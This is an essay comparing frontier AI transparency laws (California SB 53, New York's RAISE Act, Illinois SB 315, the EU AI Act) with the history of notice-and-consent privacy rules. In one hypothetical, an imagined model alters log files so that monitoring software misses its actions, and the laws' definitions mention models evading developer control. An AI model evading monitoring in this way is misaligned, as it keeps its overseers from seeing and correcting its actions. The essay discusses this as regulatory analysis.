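# Will AI Transparency Laws Repeat the Failure of Notice-and-Consent Privacy Rules?

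## How fair information principles turned into notice and consent

AI transparency laws require the companies that develop the most capable AI models to publish or report how they assess severe risks, what a new model can do, and which serious incidents have occurred. One of these laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. Lawmakers have used disclosure for much longer in privacy law, which since the 1970s has relied largely on telling people what organisations do with their data and asking them to agree. Many scholars who have studied the result regard it as a failure. Whether the AI laws will fail too depends on which part of the privacy approach failed.

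A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to publish or report information, as distinct from an obligation to behave in a certain way. A rule that a food company must print the ingredients on the packet is a disclosure duty; a rule that it must keep rats out of the factory is not. How much a disclosure duty achieves depends on what the company has to say, who reads it, whether those readers can act on it, who checks it, and what follows if it is false. Notice and consent adds a further step. An organisation may use personal data once it has told the person and the person has agreed, or has failed to object. (American writers often say "notice and choice".)

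Legislators like disclosure rules because they require few difficult decisions. In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, the philosopher Daniel Susser (2019) explains that a regulator who polices notices does not have to decide which uses of data are acceptable, or decide again whenever the technology changes. The regulator only has to check whether a company does what its notice says. He adds that companies stay free to find new uses for data after they have collected it, while people who care about privacy can refuse and people who don't can trade their data for a service. Disclosure rules are also hard to oppose because they forbid nothing, and the technology industry has lobbied for them, according to *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy*, a chapter of the book *The Privacy Fallacy*. The chapter treats privacy notices as part of a wider pattern in which Congress and the federal agencies,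 from the 1970s to the 1990s, generally preferred disclosure schemes to rules about conduct.

### The code of 1973

The first proposals for privacy law asked for a good deal more than notices. In the early 1970s the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare appointed a committee to study what computers were doing to record keeping. Its members included lawyers, state officials, computer executives and social service managers, and they heard more than 100 witnesses. Their report, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, came out in 1973. The committee concluded that computers had made it much easier for record systems to affect people than for people to affect record systems, and it asked Congress to enact a Code of Fair Information Practice resting on five principles:

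- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
- People must have a way to find out what a record says about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must have a way to stop information given for one purpose from serving another purpose without their consent.
- People must have a way to correct or amend a record about them.
- Any organisation that creates, keeps, uses or passes on such records must make sure the data are reliable for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

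Lawyers now call these rules and their many descendants the fair information practice principles, or FIPPs.

To carry out its principles, the committee proposed detailed duties, most of which did not depend on anyone's consent. An organisation would have to log every access to its data, remove out-of-date data from its computer files, and keep records accurate enough for fair decisions about people. It would have to set penalties for employees who punished a colleague for taking evidence of bad practice to the authorities or the press. Notice was another of these duties, and it was meant for the public at large rather than for a customer about to sign something. Once a year, the organisation would have to publish a notice about each system, including the number of people on file, the sources of the data, every type of use, and the name of the person responsible. It would have to announce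 a new system early enough for the people affected to comment. Violations would carry criminal penalties, and individuals could sue, alone or as a class, for damages and legal costs.

Congress passed the Privacy Act the following year, adopting the five principles but binding only federal agencies. It passed laws for private companies one problem at a time. In *Setting Standards for Fair Information Practice in the U.S. Private Sector* (1994), the legal scholar Joel Reidenberg traced this approach to an American reluctance to restrict flows of information. He observed that industry had by then spent almost twenty years avoiding legal rules by promoting its own policies.

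The Privacy Act also created a study commission, which reported in 1977. In *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, the law professor Fred Cate (2006) credits the commission with perhaps the broadest set of principles any American body has produced. The commission wanted to ban organisations from collecting a few kinds of information. But it also wanted individuals to learn more in advance so that they could check unreasonable demands. Where interests conflicted, it preferred to let each person decide how to balance them, and much of the later law grew from that preference.

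In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issued guidelines with eight principles. An organisation should limit the data it collects, keep them accurate, state what they are for, use them only for that purpose and protect them. It should also be open about its practices, let people see and correct their records, and answer for following the other principles. Cate points out that some of these bound an organisation whatever the individual wanted. For example, an individual could not waive an organisation's duty to keep data secure. Consent mattered chiefly as an exception, allowing an organisation to put data to a new and incompatible use that would otherwise have required legal authority.

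### The Federal Trade Commission's shorter list

In the mid-1990s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers against unfair and deceptive business practices, began urging commercial websites to post privacy policies. In 1998 it reviewed the American, Canadian and European codes and told Congress that they shared five core principles: notice, choice, access, security and enforcement. In 2000 it proposed a law based on the first four. The table compares that proposal with the two earlier texts.

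| Duty | 1973 code | OECD Guidelines, 1980 | FTC proposal, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness about record systems | Yes, with yearly public notice | Yes | Notice to consumers |
| Limits on collection | No general limit | Yes | None |
| No new purpose without consent | Yes | Yes, unless the law allows it | A choice about further uses |
| Accurate and reliable data | Yes | Yes | No separate duty, but people may correct errors |
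| Access and correction | Yes | Yes | Yes, within reason |
| Security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sanctions or accountability | Criminal penalties and private suits | Accountability principle | Outside the four principles |

The limit on collection disappeared, and the general duty of openness shrank to a statement to the site's own users. The limit on how data could be used became a requirement to offer users options. Cate writes that the duty to keep data accurate also disappeared. This is true of the law the agency proposed in 2000, but the agency's 1998 list still included accuracy under integrity and security. The agency also dropped enforcement from its list of principles in 2000, though it still described enforcement as essential.

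In 1998 FTC staff examined more than 1,400 sites. The agency announced that in a sample of 674 representing all US commercial sites, 92% were collecting personal information but only 14% gave any notice of their practices. Congress responded by passing a children's online privacy law four months later, as the FTC told legislators in 1999. For adults, the agency gave self-regulation more time. A 1999 survey by Mary Culnan of Georgetown University then found some privacy disclosure on 66% of sites, and the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) put the figure at 88%.

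Part of that increase comes from differences in sampling. The 1998 figure covers commercial sites of every size, while the later surveys sampled busy ones (in 2000, those with at least 39,000 visitors a month). Among the most popular sites, the share rose less steeply, from 71% to 93% to 100%. Still, posting something about privacy had become normal within two years of the agency's first report.

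In the random sample from 2000, 20% of the sites that collected identifying information had disclosures that addressed, at least in part, all four principles (notice, choice, access and security). Among the most popular sites, 42% did. Counting only notice and choice, the figures were 41% and 60%. These numbers are generous, because the reviewers gave credit whenever a statement held for at least some information. For example, a site got credit for access if it let visitors update an email address, and for security if it had a single sentence about it.

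The reviewers also relied on what the sites said and did not check whether they kept their promises. The 20% therefore counts sites that claimed to follow all four principles, at least in part, and the share that actually did so is unknown. The FTC compared statements with behaviour on one point. Staff checked whether outside companies were trying to place cookies, the small files that let them recognise a visitor again, and found this at 57% of the sites in the random sample. Of those sites, 22% told visitors about it. Only about half of the 27 sites in the random sample that displayed a privacy seal, the industry's badge of approval, covered all four principles.

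Three of the five commissioners voted to ask Congress for the law. Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented in *Prepared Statement on Privacy Online* (2000), calling the report "embarrassingly flawed" and objecting that the majority had abandoned self-regulation without good reason. Commissioner Thomas Leary, who agreed in part, wrote in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) that more sites now mentioned privacy, but that consumers did not necessarily know more, and the mere mention might lead people to believe a site protected them when it didn't. Congress never passed the general law, and nearly two decades later Susser described a country where companies wrote their own policies and the FTC used its powers against deception to hold companies to them.

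### Cate's argument and an earlier warning

Cate argues that this sequence distorted the law's purpose. The early principles combined substantive duties, which limited what an organisation could do with data, with procedural duties, which governed what it had to tell people and ask them. Regulators kept the procedural duties. Once they treated individual control as the goal, a notice could contain almost any terms, however unfair, as long as it was accurate and the person clicked to agree. Companies then focused on sending the right notice at the right time, and enforcers focused on catching those that hadn't, while poor security at the companies holding the data went largely unexamined.

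His clearest case is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, on financial privacy. It placed only three substantive limits on the use of personal information, and one of those applied only if the customer opted out. It also required every financial institution to send customers a privacy notice each year, even if nothing had changed. Institutions mailed roughly two billion notices for the first deadline in July 2001, at an estimated cost of $2 billion to $5 billion. By mid-August, fewer than 5% of consumers had opted out. Some of the others may have been content, but in a survey that September, 35% of respondents could not recall receiving a notice, although the average American had received a dozen or more.

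The law professor Arthur Miller, who later sat on the committee behind the 1973 report, warned of these problems in March 1967, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee about a proposed federal data centre. In a passage quoted in *Comments of Prof. Steven M. Bellovin* (2018), he cautioned against treating consent as a "universal solvent". He said that a form spelling out the full consequences would probably be too complex for the average citizen to understand, and that in many cases the government would coerce consent by making it a condition of applying for a job, a contract or a subsidy. Forty years later, Cate reported that one of the largest American financial institutions had no difficulty with European consent rules, because it printed the consent clause above the signature line on the form that customers had to sign to open an account.

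Cate's position leans toward business. He advised a policy centre at a law firm, and much of his chapter concerns the costs companies face. His proposed replacement would focus on uses of data that cause tangible harm, meaning damage to persons or property, and would mostly leave collection alone. That is narrower than what the OECD agreed in 1980. But his history does not depend on his proposal, and critics who want much stricter rules give a similar account.

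### Whether the principles were sound

One defence of the FIPPs is that nobody really tried them. Cate criticises the narrow, procedural version and wants to reclaim the broader original. *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy* does not blame the principles either, but attributes the failure to the theory underneath them. That theory, borrowed from nineteenth-century economics of contract, holds that people weigh the information they have and choose what suits them. If that is the cause, rewriting the principles will not be enough.

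Europe offers a partial test because its law kept the broad duties. The Data Protection Directive of 1995 limited the purposes for which organisations could use data and required the data to be accurate and proportionate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced it in 2018, does the same. But Cate found that national laws under the directive concentrated on notice and consent in practice, and Susser sees the same emphasis in the GDPR. Elettra Bietti, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, finds that data protection authorities and courts keep returning to informed consent and user control when they interpret the regulation, without asking whether either deserves that priority. Keeping substantive duties in the statute therefore does not by itself prevent a drift toward notice and consent, since an authority can check a notice more easily than it can judge how an organisation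 uses data.

Stuart Shapiro (2021), in *Time to Modernize Privacy Risk Assessment*, thinks the principles themselves are flawed because they take a system's purpose as given. An analyst who applied the FIPPs to a system for keeping political dossiers on ordinary citizens would ask whether the dossiers were accurate, secure and open to correction, but not whether they should exist.

The defence seems about half right. The 1973 code included duties that consent could not waive, such as logging every access. Cate's evidence does not show that such duties fail, because American law never imposed them on most companies. But the code's limit on using data for new purposes had an exception for consent from the beginning, so anyone who could get a signature could avoid the limit, and Miller had already explained how easy signatures are to get.

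### Notice without consent

Susser accepts nearly all of the criticism of notice and consent but argues that it applies to consent rather than notice. Someone who consents usually gives up a right and takes on responsibility for the outcome, which requires a deep understanding of the choice that no privacy notice supplies. Notices have other uses that require less understanding. A dissident who learns that an app passes data to third parties can stop using it or feed it false information. A person who learns that software is deciding a benefits claim knows to contest the decision. Regulators and privacy organisations can also use notices, since they employ lawyers and technologists who can cope with a long technical document. Writing a notice can also force a company to find out what it does with data. Susser cites Peter Swire's finding that many banks traced their own data flows for the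 first time in order to draft the Gramm-Leach-Bliley notices, and that some practices ended as a result.

Susser assumes that notice will supplement substantive rules that already block the worst practices, and he concedes that some people take the existence of a privacy policy as a sign of protection, much as Leary feared. Most of the benefits he lists are only possibilities, and his main evidence is Swire's example of the banks. His distinction still matters for AI because the new transparency laws require only notice, not consent. Their success depends heavily on the regulators, journalists, investors, insurers and researchers who read disclosures on behalf of others and act on them.

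AI transparency laws can be checked for three failures seen in privacy regulation. The first is that people don't read notices, so publishing them changes nothing. The second is consent fatigue, the habit of agreeing without thought that people form when organisations ask for consent too often. The third is symbolic compliance, in which a company creates policies, offices and documents to show that it obeys a law but doesn't change the conduct the law is aimed at. As an example, Shapiro describes how privacy impact assessments, the written reviews that US federal agencies must carry out for their information systems, tend to describe a system against a checklist instead of analysing how it could affect people. Consent fatigue can arise only where people are asked for consent, but the other two failures can arise wherever organisations produce documents.

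## What frontier AI transparency laws require

Four laws set the main disclosure duties for companies that develop the most capable AI models. Three are US state laws, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. California's SB 53 came first (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, usually called SB 315. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. The fourth law, the European Union's AI Act, has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

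The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their wording. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and those changes became law in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment adopted California's revenue test for the largest developers and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois then used the same template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, and added a duty to undergo outside audits.

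### Who has to disclose, and about what

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many different tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 2.9 million days to do that many, so finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 such chips.

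A company that has trained or started to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has most of the duties. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report on each new frontier model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that ignored these duties would face no fine under those clauses.

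The state laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
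- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide is therefore outside these laws, and so is software that discriminates between job applicants.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
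| Models | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same | General-purpose models; more duties above 10^25 |
| Most duties fall on | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of models with "systemic risk" |
| Published | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, with rules on publishing audit results | Summary of training data; other summaries where needed |
| Sent to a public body | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Same, plus a filing on ownership | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Full framework and model report; incident reports |
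| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Trust but verify

The ideas behind SB 53 come from a group of experts whom California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, his narrower bill, into a transparency bill. His press release on the changes, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credited the report's "trust, but verify" approach.

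*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma from which the argument starts. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in policies that don't work, but if lawmakers wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. Because most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies, the law lets them design their own ways of managing risk and makes them disclose the evidence behind those choices, while officials check their claims. Legislators can then use what officials learn to write better rules. On this reasoning, SB 53 could be worth having even if it changed little about how companies behave, because the state would learn what to do next.

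Singer and his co-authors favour the approach, though one now works at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives the incident reports. But they say the state still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

SB 53 is weaker on verification than on disclosure. It makes companies produce documents, which officials can compare with one another and with what employees report. But it gives no official the power to test a model or to inspect the raw results of a company's own tests. California has started to fill this gap. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that the governor recently signed one bill on organisations that verify AI systems and another that creates a state register of AI auditors. It also recommends standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing and a power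 to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, but none of these proposals was law in December 2026.

### A new model under SB 53

Suppose a company called Halden, which had $2 billion in revenue last year, plans to train a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, more than it has used for any previous model. Halden becomes a large frontier developer the day training starts, because the definition includes a company that has begun training a model and intends to pass the compute threshold.

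From then on, Halden must have a safety framework on its website. SB 53 lists ten subjects the framework must address, including how Halden decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if so, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Halden must also explain how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around the company's oversight.

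The company decides what to write under each heading. SB 53 doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so Halden could promise very little. But it must then keep its promises and review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The public may therefore learn of a weaker safeguard up to a month after Halden adopts it.

**Internal use.** Training ends in March, and for four months Halden's engineers use the model to write software. Halden doesn't have to publish anything about the model yet, because a company must publish a model report only once it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment.

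During these months, Halden's main duty is to send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. The office could learn in June about a risk from a model that the public first hears of in July.

**Release.** When Halden offers the model to customers in July, it must publish a model report before or at the same time. (SB 53 calls this a transparency report, and it can form part of a longer system card or model card.) Much of the required content is undemanding:

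- the company's website and a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use

Because Halden is a large developer, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. If no outside evaluators took part, Halden can say so and still comply. No official has to read the report before the model goes on sale. Halden may black out material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

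**Incident.** In September, Halden's staff discover that the model has been altering log files during ordinary work, so that the monitoring software misses some of its actions. Whether Halden must report this depends on what counts as a critical safety incident. SB 53 recognises four types:

- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
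- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Halden's case could fit the last type. But the company is the first to judge whether the behaviour shows materially increased risk, and staff who would rather not report it have some room to argue that it doesn't. If the company concludes that it does, it has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

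The first type has a large gap. If hackers copied Halden's model and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require Halden to report the theft, even though Halden could no longer control who used the model or for what. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, but they would be unlikely to know about this theft.

**Penalty.** Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The violations are a missing document, an unreported incident, a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a failure to follow the framework. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is not a violation. The maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.05% of Halden's annual revenue.

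### What New York and Illinois change

New York gives developers much less time to report an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first on a natural reading. Halden therefore couldn't delay its report by delaying a formal finding. New York also requires a fuller framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. A developer that wants a different schedule for its summaries on internal use needs the state's agreement, whereas in California it only has to announce one.

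New York's RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and makes large developers pay for it. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must keep a current statement on file that identifies its main owners and gives contact details. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The office can also write rules that add reporting or publication requirements, such as what a company must share after an incident, so developers' duties could grow without a new vote in the legislature. California's emergency office has no such general power.

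The Illinois governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The most significant addition is an annual third-party audit of a developer's claims or conduct by a body it does not control. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the others, and that only the Attorney General can enforce the law.

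### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Each provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it used for training. It must also keep technical documentation that includes the computing power used for training, and provide it to regulators on request. Finally, it must give information to companies that build products on the model. Some open-source models are subject to lighter rules.

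Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute.

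The duty to reduce risk goes further than disclosure. If Halden published an honest report about a serious risk and admitted that it had done nothing about it, that would be a breach in the EU, but in California only if Halden had promised in its own framework to do something.

A Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, details how companies can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to use another method. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, normally by the time the model reaches the market. They have to publish summaries of these documents only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office therefore receives much more information than California's regulator, but the public may receive less than in California.

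The code's deadlines for an initial incident report depend on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

So if Halden had signed the code, it would have to report the theft that SB 53 lets it keep secret. It would also risk a larger fine for breaking the law, since the maximum for a company with $2 billion in turnover is $60 million, 60 times California's limit for a single violation.

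### Models below the computing threshold

The American laws assume that the most capable models take the most computing power to train. That may no longer hold at 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

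SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A figure for the original run alone could have been misleading, but Anthropic's apparently includes the later stages, according to a Twitter clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. If so, Anthropic's figure covers much the same training as the statutory total, and most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under California law.

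Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer. Its revenue is far above $500 million, and a company needs to have trained, or begun training, only one frontier model, no matter how long ago. Kaplan's statement covered most of the year's models, so there may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations and that some of its Opus models used less.

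The company's status doesn't bring its smaller models under the law, however, because SB 53 attaches nearly every duty to frontier models in particular. For a Claude model below the threshold, the definitions lead to the following results:

- **Framework:** Anthropic must have one, but it only has to apply to the company's frontier models.
- **Model report:** None is due, because the duty arises when a company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.
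- **Internal use:** Anthropic doesn't have to send the state a summary of the risks.
- **Incidents:** SB 53 encourages reports about other foundation models but does not require them.
- **False statements:** The ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk doesn't apply, since the law defines that risk as coming from a frontier model.

SB 53 might still reach smaller models, because it penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, and a company could write a framework that applies to all its models. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce the framework for the smaller models, since the company could argue that the law only requires one for frontier models and that anything beyond this was voluntary.

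The protection for whistleblowers is a clearer exception. It is in a separate part of SB 53, where "catastrophic risk" covers harm from any foundation model. An Anthropic employee who manages such risks could therefore give the Attorney General reasonable evidence that a model below the threshold posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even though Anthropic had no duty to report that danger. Anthropic could not lawfully retaliate against the employee.

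A company that kept every model below 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer, however high its revenue or capable its models, so none of these requirements would apply to it, including the whistleblower provisions. In his comment, Nesov supposes that one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that improvements since then have made training about three times as efficient. A company with those improvements could train an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations, and a slightly more efficient company could stay below the threshold and have no obligations under the law.

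New York and Illinois use the same threshold and have the same problem. The EU has less of a problem because a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is well within its systemic-risk class, but further efficiency gains could eventually undermine that limit too.

Computing power still has two advantages as a threshold. A developer can calculate it before training begins, which it can't do with a model's capabilities, and the calculation is fairly simple. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider both when it reviews the definitions each year. But the department must also consider whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a model, which is difficult with a computing threshold. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of some Opus models took 3 × 10^26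 operations, and revised that estimate after Anthropic's statement. The model report doesn't have to include the figure, so if a company releases a model without a report, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the law.

The first of these reviews is due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology invited public comments on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page but accepted only those it received before 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's statement. The department can still consider the statement, since the law requires it to assess recent developments, but it can only recommend a change. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The same amendments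 excluded foundation models below the computing threshold. SB 53 requires judges to interpret it liberally in light of its purposes, but that gives them little room to apply a threshold lower than the 10^26 written in the law.

The legislature warned in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. It seems not to have expected that models at the frontier would fall below the threshold within a year of the law taking effect.

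### Duties that need no user's consent

Under notice and consent, a customer's click gives a company permission to use data. The frontier AI laws have no equivalent. Halden's customers don't have to agree to its safety framework, and Halden gains no permission if they do. A user can't waive a company's duty to report an incident, much as individuals could not waive the duty of security under the OECD's privacy guidelines. It also makes sense not to rely on users' consent, because the victim of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the model.

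The laws also require companies to give some information only to the state. The privacy policies that the FTC promoted in the 1990s were public. Under SB 53, incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use are exempt from California's public records law. Companies may be franker in a confidential report, and officials can receive details that would help an attacker if they were public. But fewer people can notice when a report is incomplete.

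Under SB 53, the Attorney General or the emergency office may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about them. The law makes no similar provision for the summaries of risk from internal use. The office must restrict these to staff with a specific need to know, and the annual report doesn't have to include them, even in anonymised form. Journalists and outside researchers won't have the summaries, so they can't catch a warning that those officials overlook.

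## Who reads the disclosures

A disclosure achieves little until someone reads and understands it. Privacy researchers have studied this for more than twenty years and found that nearly all ordinary users don't. The AI laws rely on expert readers instead, so it matters how many there are and what they can do.

### The cost of reading everything

The best-known estimate comes from McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*. They worked out how long an American would need each year to read the privacy policy of every website he or she visited. A typical policy among the 75 most popular sites had 2,514 words, and people with a high-school education read about 250 words a minute. From audience data, they estimated that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year, 467 of them at work and 995 at home. The calculation is then short:

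- 2,514 words ÷ 250 words a minute ≈ 10 minutes per policy
- 10 minutes × 1,462 policies ≈ 244 hours a year

That is 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. To estimate how long skimming would take, McDonald and Cranor asked 212 people to look up the answers to five questions in one of six policies, and discarded 44 results as outliers. Finding the company's street address took about 6.3 minutes, so skimming policies at that rate would still take 154 hours a year. Answering all five questions took a median of 18 to 26 minutes, depending on the policy.

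McDonald and Cranor also estimated that the time spent reading privacy policies would be worth $781 billion a year, when all online advertising in the United States was worth about $21 billion. Nearly four-fifths of the $781 billion comes from valuing time at work at twice the average wage, so their estimate of the hours is more reliable than the dollar figure. The estimate of the hours is still somewhat uncertain, because McDonald and Cranor found no yearly count of the sites people visit and extrapolated from weekly and monthly counts.

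Policies have become much longer since then. Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, collected more than 56,000 of them and found that the average length rose from 1,146 words in 2000 to 4,191 in March 2021. At the 2021 average, reading the policies of the same 1,462 sites would take more than 400 hours a year. Wagner studied mostly popular sites. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020) describes a larger collection in which policies are shorter but show a similar trend. Their median length rose from 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019.

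Privacy laws contributed to this growth. In Wagner's data, policies that mention the GDPR grew by 928 words between March and June 2018, when the regulation took effect, while those that don't grew by 159. Lawmakers had required companies to cover more subjects, and companies often copied the legal language to be safe.

The companies that make chatbots have continued the trend. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 11 providers and found that the providers' privacy policies were about 54% longer than those for traditional software. Some of the detail was outside the policies. Anthropic, for example, also had 24 help articles on privacy.

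### How many people read

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) measured how often shoppers opened software licence agreements. It used records of every web page that members of 45,091 American households visited in one month, and looked at visits to 66 software companies that posted their agreements online but didn't make customers click through them at checkout. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the agreement for at least a second. The rate hardly changed whether a "shopper" meant someone who viewed two pages or someone who began to pay. The final version, published in 2014 and covering 90 companies, reported the same rate and added that most of those who opened an agreement read only a small part of it.

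Other estimates are higher. A 2019 technical report by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to policy, cites figures from under 1% to roughly 20% for the share of people who open terms or privacy policies. But opening a policy does not mean reading it, as an experiment with an invented social network shows.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join a service called NameDrop. Its privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read, and 74% of participants skipped it by choosing a quick-join option. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and required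 users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Some 93% of participants agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

A later study, *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022), found that 83% of its older participants accepted terms that demanded a kidney or another "redundant organ". Acceptance alone is weaker evidence than reading times that people don't read the terms, since a person could notice the clause and assume that no court would enforce it.

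Real financial notices did little better. Cate reports that few customers opted out after the Gramm-Leach-Bliley mailings of 2001, with rates below 1% at many institutions, despite heavy press coverage and websites that offered to write the opt-out letters. The notices were also hard to understand. In June 2001 the chairman of a California legislative committee praised American Express's notice as a model for the industry. Three weeks later *USA Today* used the same notice as its first example of one that was difficult to comprehend. Timothy Muris, then chairman of the FTC, said that "acres of trees died to produce a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices".

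Users of AI products seem to behave much the same way. Tao and colleagues cite a survey in which only 7% of 211 users of chatbots and similar systems had opted out of letting companies train models on their data.

### Attempts to write better notices

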